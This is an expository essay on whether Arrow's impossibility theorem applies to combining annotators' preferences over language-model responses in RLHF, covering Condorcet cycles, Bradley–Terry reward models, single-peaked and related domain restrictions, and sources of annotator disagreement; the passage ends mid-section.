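# Do preferences over language-model responses escape Arrow's impossibility theorem?

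## What does Arrow's theorem say about combining judgements of model responses?

Arrow's impossibility theorem, which Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950, is a result in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a common decision. It concerns rules that combine several people's rankings of the same options into one ranking for the group. Arrow listed a few mild conditions for such a rule and showed that no rule meets them all when there are three or more options.

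For decades, researchers applied Arrow's theorem to choices among candidates, budgets and public projects. More recently, they have asked what it means for language models, because developers train these models on the judgements of many people who disagree. Anyone who trains on such judgements uses some rule for combining them, even if they haven't written it down. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) locates that rule in the loss function, the formula that training is designed to minimise, so changing the loss changes the voting system.

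### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model can give many different responses to the same prompt, such as a user's question, each with some probability. The usual way to make the responses people like more probable is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe the standard method in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Developers collect several responses to a prompt and show them, two at a time, to annotators, who say which is better. The developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that gives each response a single score. Then they train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

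Fitting the scores takes an assumption about how scores turn into choices, and the common one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses, the probability that an annotator picks a over b is

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

The log-odds of picking response a over response b equal the difference in their scores, r(a) − r(b). If the scores are equal, each response is picked half the time. If a's score is higher by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), a is picked two times in three, and if it is higher by 2, a is picked about 88% of the time. The developers choose the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable.

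For the last step, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, write the usual objective as a trade. Training looks for the model π that maximises, on average over prompts,

(average score of π's responses) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is a reference model, typically the language model before this step. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of π differ from those of π₀, and τ sets how heavily that difference is penalised. The solution is found by multiplying each response's probability under π₀ by exp(r/τ), then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one.

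*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that the RLHF pipeline assumes that each annotator has a preference, that the comparison captures it, and that combining the judgements of annotators who disagree recovers a true signal. This is sensible if annotators are all making noisy guesses at one right answer. But in an example from *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), 60% of annotators want direct responses and 40% want careful caveats. There is no single right answer to recover here, and training on the average favours direct responses. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that technical reports often give only partial or implicit reasons, or none, for how developers select annotators and combine their judgements.

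### Arrow's conditions, applied to responses

If each annotator could rank a whole list of responses to one prompt, their rankings together would form a preference profile. A reward model also yields a ranking, because the responses can be sorted by score, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) observes. So RLHF is the kind of rule Arrow studied, which turns many rankings into one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions on such rules.

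Unrestricted domain requires the rule to work on every possible profile. Arrow imposed this condition because whoever picks the rule does so before knowing what people prefer. Even with only three responses, one annotator has 13 possible rankings if ties are allowed, so three annotators have 13³ = 2,197 possible profiles. A developer is in roughly the same position as whoever picks the rule, because the same training code has to run on prompts about topics as different as tax forms and abortion.

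Unanimity, also known as the Pareto condition, requires that if every annotator prefers a to b, the combined ranking places a above b. Reward modelling can violate this condition, even though it is hard to object to. Ge and colleagues proved this for linear reward models, which score a response by a weighted sum of its features. The same weights must score every response, so the best Bradley–Terry fit may put b above a even though every annotator preferred a. This violation does not occur if the reward model can give any response any score.

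Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the group's ranking of a against b depend only on how annotators rank a against b. For responses, this means that the order of two scores should not depend on which other responses are in the comparison set. Ordinary RLHF breaks this condition because, as Ge and colleagues report from earlier work, unrestricted Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the average probability that annotators prefer it to another response drawn from the comparison set. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia shows how Borda scores violate the condition. Three annotators rank four responses abcd, bacd and bacd, and a response gets four points for each first place, down to one for each last place. Response b has 11 points and a has 10. If the first annotator moves b to the bottom, giving acdb, b drops to 9 points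 and a wins, even though no annotator has changed their ranking of a against b.

Most practical voting rules violate independence of irrelevant alternatives in some cases, and Conitzer and colleagues take this to be the general lesson of the literature after Arrow. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives a weaker condition that the Borda count meets, under which the ranking of a and b may also depend on how many options each voter places between them. This is a modest concession in an election but a more serious one in RLHF, because the developers choose which responses to sample, and their choice can affect how a and b are ranked.

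The no-dictator condition rules out an annotator whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else prefers. According to Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, real RLHF datasets typically hold only one comparison for any given pair of responses, so one annotator settles that pair. This doesn't make anyone a dictator in Arrow's sense, because a different annotator may settle the next pair.

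Finally, the group's ranking must be complete, meaning it compares every pair of responses, and transitive, meaning that if a is above b and b is above c, then a is above c. A reward model meets this condition because it ranks responses by numerical scores. Majority voting can violate it, since majorities may prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a.

### Three annotators and a cycle

Suppose that three annotators rank three responses, best first, as abc, bca and cab. This example goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. The first and third annotators prefer a to b, the first and second prefer b to c, and the second and third prefer c to a. Each comparison therefore has a two-thirds majority, or a majority margin (the share in favour minus the share against) of one third, and the three majority preferences form a circle, called a Condorcet cycle. The profile has no Condorcet winner, meaning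 a response that a majority prefers to each of the others, because each response loses to another by two votes to one.

None of the annotators is confused. Each has a perfectly orderly ranking, and the disorder appears only when one adds them up.

No scores can match the majorities, because r(a) would have to exceed r(b), r(b) would have to exceed r(c), and r(c) would have to exceed r(a). Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a score gap of 0.69, so the three gaps around the cycle should add up to 2.08, but score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score. It therefore predicts a 50% chance of winning for each response in every pairwise contest, although each contest was won two to one. Training on these scores leaves the three responses in the same proportions to one another as in the reference model.

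### Why the conditions clash

Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except the one requiring an orderly ranking. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) prove that any rule meeting the other four conditions produces a cycle on some profile. They also prove the stronger result that on some profile the cycle includes every option, leaving no first, second or last place.

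The reason lies mostly with independence. It makes the rule settle each pair separately, and then transitivity demands that the separately made pieces fit together. One can see what this does to power within the group by following a standard proof, which both *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) and *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) present. Call a group of annotators decisive if the result follows them whenever they agree about a pair. By unanimity, all the annotators together are decisive. Take any decisive group with at least two members and split it in two. Let one part rank the responses abc, let the other part rank them bca, and let everyone outside the group rank them cab. (This is the cycle from before, with groups in place of single people.)

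The whole decisive group prefers b to c, so the result ranks b above c. If the result also ranks a above c, the abc part has prevailed against everybody else, because only that part prefers a to c. If it does not, then a ranks below b, and the bca part has prevailed against everybody else, because only that part prefers b to a. By independence, the outcome for that pair does not depend on where people ranked the third response, so the same part would prevail whenever people were divided the same way on that pair.

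A group of annotators that can decide one pair of responses can decide every pair. Suppose the combined ranking puts x above y whenever everyone in the group does, even if everyone else prefers y. Let the group's members rank four responses in the order w, x, y, z, and let everyone else put y above x, w above x and y above z. The combined ranking puts w above x and y above z by unanimity, and x above y because the group does. By transitivity, it also puts w above z, however the other annotators rank those two. A group that can decide every pair is called decisive, and every decisive group of two or more contains a smaller decisive group. Repeatedly splitting the group therefore leads to a single decisive annotator, who is a dictator.

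Arrow proved that each rule fails on at least one profile, but his theorem does not show how often such profiles occur. If annotators' actual rankings never come close to a cycle, majority voting works well on them. The theorem alone is therefore not evidence that anyone has trained a model badly.

### When a reward model can follow the majority

Liu and colleagues ask whether any reward model matches one particular set of majority preferences, which is a narrower question than Arrow's. A reward model matches if it scores a higher than b whenever a majority prefers a to b. The scores need not fit the Bradley–Terry formula or any other. Assuming that no pair is tied, they prove that such a reward model exists if and only if the majority preferences over the responses contain no Condorcet cycle.

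One direction is the argument about a, b and c again: scores that followed a cycle would have to exceed themselves. For the other direction, suppose there is no cycle, and start from any response. If a majority prefers some other response to it, move to that one, and carry on. The walk can never return to a response it has left, since that would make a cycle, and the list is finite, so it stops at a response that nothing beats. Because there are no ties, this response beats all the others. Give it the highest score, take it off the list and repeat with what remains. The result is a full set of scores that agrees with every majority. (Liu and colleagues build the same ordering in a slightly different way, by stringing the responses into one chain.)

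The assumption about ties is harmless when an odd number of annotators all give strict rankings, but otherwise it can matter. For example, if one annotator ranks three responses cab and another ranks them bca, they split evenly on a against b and on b against c, and both prefer c to a. There is no cycle of strict majorities, but no reward model can give tied responses equal scores and also score c above a, because the two ties would make all three scores equal.

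If there are no ties, anyone looking for cycles in data needs to check only triples, because any cycle contains a cycle of three. This result comes from the same paper. To prove it, suppose the shortest cycle has more than three members, each beating the next and the last beating the first. If the last beats the second, leaving out the first gives a shorter cycle, which is a contradiction. If the second beats the last, then the first, second and last form a cycle of three, which is again a contradiction.

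A cycle also does not always prevent a clear choice. In one of the paper's examples, three of four responses form a cycle, and the fourth beats them with majorities of 53%, 52% and 51%. No reward model can match all the majorities in this example, but the fourth response is a Condorcet winner and an obvious one to give the user.

### How far the theorem reaches

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) was an early application of Arrow's theorem to RLHF. Mishra restates Arrow's conditions for annotators and concludes that any voting rule that meets them must give all authority to a single annotator. Mishra also draws on a related theorem about individual rights by the economist Amartya Sen, and recommends that developers publish their voting rules and build models for narrower groups of users. In a footnote, Mishra rightly adds that the ban on dictators is a weak guarantee, because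 a rule that gave all power to two annotators would satisfy it.

The application is sound within its limits, but it has two minor flaws. First, Mishra's list of conditions omits unrestricted domain, the only condition that facts about annotators could make unnecessary. Second, the worked example is odder than Mishra acknowledges. Of the annotators, 30% rank three outputs abc, 45% rank them bca and 25% rank them cab. Mishra says that a plurality vote selects a and a majority rule selects b, but these results appear to be swapped, because b has the most first choices, with 45%, and a wins only in a runoff, after c is eliminated and its supporters move to a. The rankings also form a Condorcet cycle, since 55% of annotators prefer a to b, 75% prefer b to c and 70% prefer c to a.

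Later writers have been more careful about whether the theorem applies to model responses at all. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that voters in an election can rank the whole of a fixed slate, whereas annotators in RLHF each see only a few of endless possible responses. The reward model must also score responses that nobody has judged. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that impossibility results like Arrow's are suggestive but not decisive here, and *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* uses the theorem only as conceptual motivation.

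These differences mostly fail to weaken the theorem, however. It already applies to one prompt with three responses and complete rankings from everyone, and a rule that cannot cope with that case will hardly be rescued by more responses and patchier data. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the parallel point about elections that recur with new candidates.)

A better reason for doubt is that Arrow required a full ranking, whereas a language model needs a probability for each response. In RLHF the ranking is an intermediate step, and how much of it matters depends on τ. When τ is sizeable, every score affects the final probabilities. As τ approaches zero, only the top of the ranking matters. Liu and colleagues analyse this second case because τ is small in practice. It is therefore an open question how much of a full ranking a developer has reason to require.

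### Three ways out

RLHF already drops Arrow's independence condition. A developer has three other ways to respond to the theorem: collect more information from annotators than rankings, accept a combined result that isn't a full ranking, or find that annotators' preferences are more orderly than Arrow assumed.

Collecting more information than rankings means asking people how strongly they feel. Arrow excluded such information because he thought nobody could compare the strength of one person's preference with another's. If annotators could grade responses in a shared vocabulary (good, acceptable, terrible), then ranking responses by their median grade would satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. But if people may have very different thresholds for awarding a grade, a similar impossibility result holds. Sen showed that numerical strengths of preference don't avoid the impossibility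 either, unless they can be compared between people.

Whitfill and Slocum measured how strongly annotators prefer one language-model response to another. They point out that plain comparisons count fixing a medical error and fixing a spelling mistake as one win each, and they prove that no method using only such comparisons can always find the best model. They therefore asked annotators how much they would pay to swap one response for a better one, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. A model trained on these judgements predicted held-out ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain comparisons, which is good evidence that annotators can report intensities. The study is less informative about Arrow's problem, because it assumes that the only preference to satisfy is the developer's. To pool the annotators' judgements, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's figures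 by the spread of those figures, which amounts to deciding that everyone feels equally strongly.

Asking for less than a full ranking does not easily avoid Arrow's result. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if the group's strict preferences must be transitive but its ties need not be, every rule that meets Arrow's other conditions creates an oligarchy, a set of people who get their way when they agree and who can each block any strict group preference opposed to their own. Conitzer and colleagues note that a theorem similar to Arrow's also applies when one asks only for a single winner or a set of acceptable responses.

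Letting the rule choose a probability distribution over responses, which is what a language model already is, offers a partial way around Arrow's theorem. For the three annotators whose preferences form a cycle, giving a, b and c a probability of one third each produces a mix that no other mix beats on average. Such a mix is called a von Neumann winner or, in older terminology, a maximal lottery. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) connects maximal lotteries with Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF.

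The remaining way out is a domain restriction, a limit on which rankings, or combinations of rankings, annotators may hold. Arrow accepted that unrestricted domain is the wrong condition when one knows something about people's preferences in advance. If several people are dividing a pie and each cares only about the size of their own slice, a rule need not handle someone who wants a smaller one. Similarly, annotators who judge the replies to a medical question might all place them on one line from blunt to cautious, and differ only in which point they like best. Such preferences are single-peaked, and majority voting on them never produces a cycle when the number of annotators is odd.

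## Which restrictions on preferences keep majority rule consistent?

Suppose a language model answers the same question in 100, 200 and 400 words, and annotators care only about length. Their preferences are single-peaked if each annotator has a favourite length and likes responses less the further they are from it in either direction. An annotator whose favourite is the 200-word response may rank either of the others second. If an annotator wants either a quick answer or a thorough one, and so ranks the 200-word response last, that ranking has a valley at 200 words and is not single-peaked. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, prove that a ranking is single-peaked on a line exactly when it has no valleys, meaning that no response is ranked below both a response on its left and one on its right.

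A profile is single-peaked if the responses can be placed on a line so that each annotator likes them less as they get further from that annotator's favorite in either direction. The line must be the same for every annotator, but it need not be length, and nobody has to know it in advance.

### Why the median response wins

Let five annotators rank the three responses as follows.

| Annotators | Best | Second | Worst |
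|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 100 words | 200 words | 400 words |
| 3 | 200 words | 100 words | 400 words |
| 4 and 5 | 400 words | 200 words | 100 words |

The 200-word response beats both the 100-word and the 400-word responses by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, although only one annotator likes it best and a count of first choices would put it last. The 100-word response beats the 400-word response, also by three to two, so the majority ranking is 200, 100, 400 words.

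The economist Duncan Black published the general result in 1948. He considered a committee that votes on every pair of motions and adopts the motion, if any, that beats all the others (Vlek, *Duncan Black*). Black proved that if the members' preferences are single-peaked, the committee adopts the median motion.

In order, the annotators' favourite lengths are 100, 100, 200, 400 and 400 words, so the median annotator is the third. Annotators 3, 4 and 5, a majority, prefer the 200-word response to anything shorter, because a shorter response is further from each of their favourites. Annotators 1, 2 and 3 prefer it to anything longer for the same reason. The argument works for any odd number of annotators, because the median annotator and everyone on one side make up more than half.

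This argument gives a winner, and repeating it gives a full ranking. After we remove the winner, the annotators' preferences are still single-peaked over the remaining responses. Annotator 3's favourite is now the 100-word response, which becomes the new median and takes second place.

Since different annotators can be the median at different steps, the majority ranking may not match any annotator's ranking. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, three annotators rank four responses abcd, bcda and cbad, and the majority ranking is bcad.

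A more direct proof that there are no cycles also shows what happens when a few annotators break the pattern. Suppose a majority cycle runs through three responses on the line, with M in the middle. M loses to one end, A, and A loses to the other end, B. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, so someone ranks B first, A second and M last. That ranking has a valley at M, which the pattern rules out.

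### Arrow's conditions and the odd annotator

Restricting the domain to single-peaked profiles gives up Arrow's demand that the rule work on every profile. With an odd number of annotators, majority rule can then meet all his other conditions. Black's theorem guarantees that the majority ranking is an ordering, and majority rule always satisfies unanimity and independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that ruling out a dictator also requires the domain to include, for each annotator, some profile in which they are not the median.

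An even number of annotators can produce ties. If annotator 3 leaves, every comparison in the example ends two to two, which is consistent with ranking all three responses equal. But the previous section's rankings, cab and bca, are also single-peaked, on the line b, c, a, and their majorities and ties don't fit any ranking. Single-peaked preferences still prevent cycles of strict majority preference, so at least one response loses to no other.

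One repair is to make the total odd by adding a phantom, an invented annotator whose ranking is single-peaked on the same line. Unanimity still holds because the real annotators outnumber the phantom, and independence holds because the phantom's ranking is the same in every profile. However, a developer would have to know the line beforehand, and the choice of phantom would affect the results, since one that ranked shorter responses higher would break ties in their favour.

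Black's theorem also assumes that the same annotators judge every pair. Suppose that, in the example, only annotator 1 compares 100 words with 200, only annotator 3 compares 200 with 400, and only annotator 4 compares 400 with 100. They choose 100, 200 and 400 respectively, which forms a cycle even though each annotator has single-peaked preferences. The proof fails here because the three "majorities" share no members. RLHF datasets typically have one judgement per pair, so a cycle in the data is poor evidence against single-peakedness.

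Single-peakedness also removes a reason to lie. If the rule picks the median favourite, annotator 1 would leave the median unchanged by asking for 50 words, and would move it away from their own favourite by asking for 400. If the rule averaged the requested lengths instead, annotators could pull the result towards their favourites by exaggerating.

### How few rankings a line allows

On a fixed line, the last-ranked response must be at one of the two ends, because any other response would rank below something on each side of it. Once that response is removed, the next-to-last must be at one end of what remains, and so on. There are therefore two choices for every place except first, so 2^(n−1) of the n! rankings of n responses are permitted. That is 4 of 6 rankings for three responses, 16 of 120 for five, and 512 of 3,628,800 for ten, or about one in 7,100.

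Lackner and Lackner (2015), in *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*, work out how often a whole profile would be single-peaked by chance. They begin with annotators who choose independently, each ranking being equally likely. There are n!/2 different lines, since reversing a line changes nothing, and for each line every one of k annotators must land on a permitted ranking. The probability is therefore at most

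(n!/2) · (2^(n−1) / n!)^k,

and for a fixed number of responses this bound becomes exact in the limit as annotators are added. Five annotators and three responses give a single-peaked profile 38% of the time. With five responses the figure is below 0.26%, and with ten it is below one in nine trillion. A small dataset that did turn out to be single-peaked would thus be good evidence of real structure.

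Real annotators don't choose rankings at random, so Lackner and Lackner also try two models in which people tend to agree. In the Pólya urn model, each annotator draws a ranking from an urn and puts it back with extra copies, so later annotators tend to repeat earlier ones. If there are enough extra copies for the second annotator to match the first about half the time, ten annotators give a single-peaked profile at least 43% of the time for five responses and at least 10% of the time for ten responses. Nearly all of that 10% is the chance that all ten annotators give exactly the same ranking, so the figure is less encouraging than it looks.

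In the Mallows model, a ranking is less likely the more pairs it reverses from a reference ranking. If each reversed pair makes a ranking five times less likely, Lackner and Lackner's bound implies that five annotators ranking five responses produce a single-peaked profile at least 39% of the time. But in all of these models every ranking has some chance of occurring, so with enough annotators, someone will almost certainly hold a ranking that doesn't fit the line.

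### Other restrictions that prevent cycles

Single-peakedness is one of several restrictions that keep majority rule consistent. The table assumes an odd number of annotators, and its last column gives the largest number of different rankings that can appear together.

| Restriction | What it guarantees | Rankings of five responses, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked on a line | Transitive majority | 16 |
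| Single-crossing | Transitive majority | 11 |
| Group-separable | Transitive majority | 16 |
| Value restriction | Transitive majority | 20 |
| Single-peaked on a tree | Condorcet winner only | 48 (on a star) |

Single-crossing preferences order the annotators on a line, instead of the responses. The line might run from novice to expert, for example. For any two responses, support switches from one to the other at most once along the line. If the median annotator prefers a to b, everyone on at least one side of them does too, and together they form a majority. This holds for every pair, so the majority ranking is the median annotator's ranking. The median annotator is not a dictator, because someone else may be the median in another profile. The rankings abc, cab and cba are single-crossing in that order, but they are not single-peaked on any line, because each response is ranked last by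 someone, and single-peaked preferences over three responses never rank the middle one last.

Preferences are group-separable if every set of two or more responses can be split into two groups such that each annotator ranks all of one group above all of the other. Annotators can disagree about which group is better. For example, two responses to a legal question might give advice and two might tell the user to see a lawyer. If each annotator prefers both pieces of advice to both referrals, or the reverse, the majority can choose between the groups and then within them. Elkind and colleagues state that this yields a transitive majority whatever the number of annotators, but ties can break transitivity here too. Suppose two annotators have the rankings abc and cab, which are group-separable with c in one group and a and b in the other. Both annotators prefer a to b, yet c ties with each of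 them.

The economist Amartya Sen proposed value restriction in 1966. It requires every set of three responses to include one that no annotator ranks first of the three, one that no annotator ranks second, or one that no annotator ranks third. Single-peaked preferences qualify because the middle response of any three never ranks last, and group-separable preferences qualify because one response of any three never ranks between the other two.

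Value restriction prevents cycles because a majority cycle requires all three rankings from Condorcet's example. If one majority prefers a to b and another prefers b to c, the two majorities share at least one annotator, who ranks the responses abc. The same reasoning applied to the other two pairs of majorities in the cycle gives an annotator who ranks them bca and another who ranks them cab. Each response then appears in each position, which value restriction forbids.

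Suppose that each annotator can hold any ranking from a permitted list, independently of the others. If the list contains abc, bca and cab, some mixture of annotators will produce a majority cycle. Value restriction is therefore also necessary for a list to guarantee a transitive majority in every group of a given odd size, from three annotators up. The longest such list has 20 rankings for five responses and 45 for six. Finding the maximum is hard, and Elkind and colleagues list larger cases as open.

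Allowing the line to branch permits many more rankings but weakens the guarantee. In 1982 Gabrielle Demange considered responses arranged on a tree, a network without loops, with preferences that are single-peaked along every path through it. A Condorcet winner always exists when the number of annotators is odd. It can be found by drawing an arrow along each link from the response the majority prefers to the other. Because the tree has no loops, some response c has only outgoing arrows, so a majority prefers c to each of its neighbours. The path from c to any more distant response d passes through one of these neighbours. Each member of the majority that prefers c to that neighbour must also prefer c to d, because otherwise the neighbour would rank below both, and the preferences would not be single-peaked along the path.

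The rest of the ranking can still contain a cycle. For example, a star could have a plain answer x at its centre and a joke a, a table b and a list of citations c on its arms. If three annotators all rank x first and then rank the arms abc, bca and cab, x beats every other response, but majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Such preferences would suit a developer who only wants the best response, but no reward model could match every majority. The result would also depend on sampling, because if the language model does not produce x, the remaining three responses have no Condorcet winner. Preferences that are single-peaked on a line remain so when any response is removed.

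### More than one dimension

Responses usually differ in more than one way. Suppose each annotator has an ideal point in a plane, with length on one axis and caution on the other, and prefers whichever response is nearer to that point. On a single line, such preferences are both single-peaked and single-crossing, which guarantees that majority rule is consistent, but in a plane majority preferences can cycle.

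Three annotators are enough for every response to lose a majority vote to some other response, provided their ideal points form a triangle. The lines along the triangle's three sides do not all meet at one point, so at least one of them misses any given response. Moving the response straight to that line brings it closer to the ideal points at both ends of that side, so two of the three annotators prefer the new version.

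The economist Charles Plott showed in 1967 that only a very special arrangement of preferences avoids this. Roughly, the winning response must be one annotator's favorite, and the other annotators must form pairs who want to change it in exactly opposite directions. A small shift in one person's taste destroys this balance. Richard McKelvey showed in the 1970s that without it, a series of majority votes can go in circles or reach practically any outcome. Both results assume that every point in the plane is available, so a choice among four actual responses may well have a Condorcet winner. The economist Gordon Tullock also remarked in 1981 that politics shows little of the predicted chaos.

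One can try to extend single-peakedness to several scales by requiring only that annotators prefer b to a when b lies between a and their favourite on every scale. Elkind and colleagues prove that this requirement is almost empty. With two scales, one can arrange any four responses so that none lies between two others on both, and then every ranking is permitted. With three scales the same is true of 16 responses, and with d scales of 2^(2^(d−1)). They suggest that this may partly explain why earlier researchers found pairs of scales that fitted 47–65% of voters in real elections. A researcher who fits two axes to rankings of four responses will always succeed, and will have learned nothing about cycles. (Bending a single line into a circle is no better, since any pattern of majorities can then occur.)

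### What a larger majority restores

When simple majority rule is unstable in several dimensions, requiring a larger majority can make it stable. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, give conditions under which no option can beat the mean voter's favourite if a challenger needs 64% of the vote. For responses, the mean voter would be an annotator whose ideal point is the average of all annotators' ideal points.

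The conditions restrict both individual preferences and how they are distributed across annotators. For any two responses, a flat boundary must separate the annotators who prefer one from those who prefer the other. This always holds when annotators prefer the response nearer to their ideal point. The density of ideal points must also satisfy a form of concavity. A bell curve and an even spread over a region without dents or holes both meet this condition, but two well-separated clusters don't.

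Take the even spread first. A challenger to the average point wins only the annotators on its own side of a flat boundary, and the average point lies on the other side. The question is how lopsided such a cut can be. In two dimensions the worst case is a triangle. A line through its average point, parallel to one side, cuts off a smaller triangle with two-thirds of the height and therefore 4/9 of the area. The challenger can have at most the other 5/9. In d dimensions the corresponding limit is

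1 − (d/(d+1))^d.

This is 50% for one dimension, 55.6% for two, 57.8% for three and 61.4% for ten. It never exceeds 1 − 1/e, about 63.2%, hence the 64% figure. The same bound holds for every log-concave density (one whose logarithm is concave) in any number of dimensions.

A fixed threshold of 64% for any number of responses helps much more with ten responses than with three. Without assumptions about preferences, the threshold must be above 90% to rule out a cycle of ten responses, because anyone with a consistent ranking agrees with at most nine of the ten links, so average support per link can reach 90% but no higher. For three responses, any threshold above two-thirds rules out a cycle without assumptions, and 64% is only slightly lower.

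A higher threshold also leaves more pairs of responses undecided. Every majority among the five annotators above was 60%, so a 64% rule would not decide any of the pairs. The guarantee can also fail when annotators are polarised. If 90% want 100 words and 10% want 400, the average is 130 words, but 90% prefer 100 words to 130.

### No restriction, and still no cycle

These restrictions are sufficient for consistent majorities but not necessary. Suppose seven annotators rank three responses, five of them abc, one bca and one cab. All three of Condorcet's rankings are present, so the profile violates value restriction, and with it every other restriction in the table. Yet the majority ranking is abc, because five of the seven annotators hold it.

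If annotators hold only these three rankings, a majority cycle occurs exactly when each ranking is held by fewer than half of them. This is because the majority prefers a to b unless at least half the annotators hold bca, and the other two links in the cycle work the same way. Mishra's example has shares of 30%, 45% and 25%, so it produces a cycle.

The restrictions thus guarantee that majority rule is consistent however many people hold each permitted ranking. For a particular set of annotators, counting the majorities is a more direct test of consistency. A violation of single-peakedness shows at most that majority rule could be inconsistent if different numbers of people held the same rankings.

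### Testing a profile and measuring how far it misses

When the line is known in advance, testing a profile is easy. One checks each annotator's ranking for valleys, looking only at sets of three consecutive responses on the line, because a ranking with any valley has one in such a set. For ten responses, this means eight checks per annotator instead of 120.

When the line is unknown, we can search for it without trying every possible order of the responses. If preferences are single-peaked, each annotator's top two responses sit next to each other on the line, their top three form an unbroken stretch, and so on. We can write each of these sets as a row of ones and zeros, with a column for each response, and check whether some order of the columns puts the ones in every row side by side. Efficient algorithms exist for this problem. The fastest tests that Elkind and colleagues describe take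 time proportional to the number of annotators times the number of responses.

Another test checks for two forbidden patterns and shows what went wrong. The first pattern is a set of three responses, each of which someone ranks last of the three. The second involves two annotators and four responses. One annotator ranks three of the responses abc and the other ranks them cba, so b must go between a and c, but both prefer the fourth response, d, to b. Whichever side of b we put d on, one of the annotators has a valley at b. For example, one person might prefer shorter answers and another longer ones, while both prefer a fourth answer to the medium-length one because it is better written.

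A single vote can destroy exact single-peakedness. In *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates*, Erdélyi, Lackner and Pfandler (2012) describe a large electorate in which everyone ranks four candidates either abcd or dcba. If one more voter ranks them abdc, the electorate is no longer single-peaked. Consistent with this, PrefLib, a standard library of preference data, contained no single-peaked profile of strict rankings when researchers checked it in 2017.

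Measuring how far a profile is from being single-peaked is more informative than checking only whether it is. Erdélyi and colleagues compare several measures, including how many voters must be removed, how many candidates must be removed, how many swaps of neighbouring candidates are needed within rankings, and how many extra lines are needed so that each voter fits at least one. In one of their examples, the rankings abcde and edcba have 100 voters each, and two other voters rank the candidates abced and edcab. The profile becomes single-peaked if those two voters or two of the five candidates are removed. Alternatively, one additional line would fit both of those voters.

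These measures suit different kinds of exception. Removing annotators makes sense if a few people misunderstood the task, and removing responses makes sense if one or two don't belong on the scale. Adding lines makes sense if some people judge by length and others by caution. Finding the fewest responses to remove is quick, but finding the fewest annotators to remove is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every case. There is, however, a fast method that never removes more than twice as many annotators as necessary. If the line is given, as it would be for length, all the measures that Erdélyi and colleagues study are quick to compute.

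A nearly single-peaked profile can still contain a cycle of three responses, but two of the three majorities must be narrow. Those two share members who rank the middle response last, and only annotators whose rankings don't fit the line rank it last. If those annotators are 10% of the total, the two majorities can overlap by at most 10%, so their sizes add up to at most 110% and their margins to at most 20 percentage points. Both could be 55%, for example, but they could not both be 60%.

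Simulations give a similar result. According to *Partial Single-Peakedness*, R. G. Niemi found in 1969 that a transitive majority becomes more likely as the single-peaked share of voters rises and as the group grows. Niemi's simulation covered only three alternatives and drew rankings at random. Larger groups are less likely to be exactly single-peaked, but a short calculation shows why they are more likely to have a transitive majority. If the single-peaked annotators are spread evenly over the four permitted rankings, three-quarters of them prefer the middle response to any given end. If they also make up more than two-thirds of all annotators, more than half of the whole group prefers the middle response to each end, even if everyone else ranks it last. Chance is less likely to overturn that majority in a larger group.

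When there are only three responses, they can always be arranged on a line so that at least two-thirds of annotators have single-peaked preferences, whatever those preferences are. The middle response on this line is the one that the fewest annotators rank last. At most a third of annotators can rank it last, and everyone else is single-peaked on the line.

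## Do people's preferences over responses line up on one axis?

Majority voting compares responses to the same prompt, so single-peakedness requires only an axis for each prompt, not one axis for everything people want from a language model. Explanations of gravity might run from childlike to technical, and summaries of a tax debate from left to right. An annotator can prefer responses in the middle of one axis and at the end of another without violating single-peakedness.

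Some disagreements clearly have this form. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why annotators disagree in two datasets of response pairs, MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five annotators per pair). They counted a disagreement if annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. This happened in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

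Length was the most common cause of disagreement the researchers identified, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, two responses to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift had 356 and 53 words. Length is a nearly ideal axis, and so is technical depth, which accounted for 10% of disagreements in both datasets.

Other causes are harder to place on a line. Format accounted for 20% and 32% of disagreements, but prose, bullet points and headed sections have no natural order, and each could be somebody's least favourite. Ambiguous prompts accounted for 20% and 22%. For example, when a user asked the model to pretend to be a database server, one response described itself as a server and the other printed a command prompt. Annotators may prefer every response that fits their reading of the request to every response that fits the other reading, a pattern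 closer to group-separability than to an ordering along a line.

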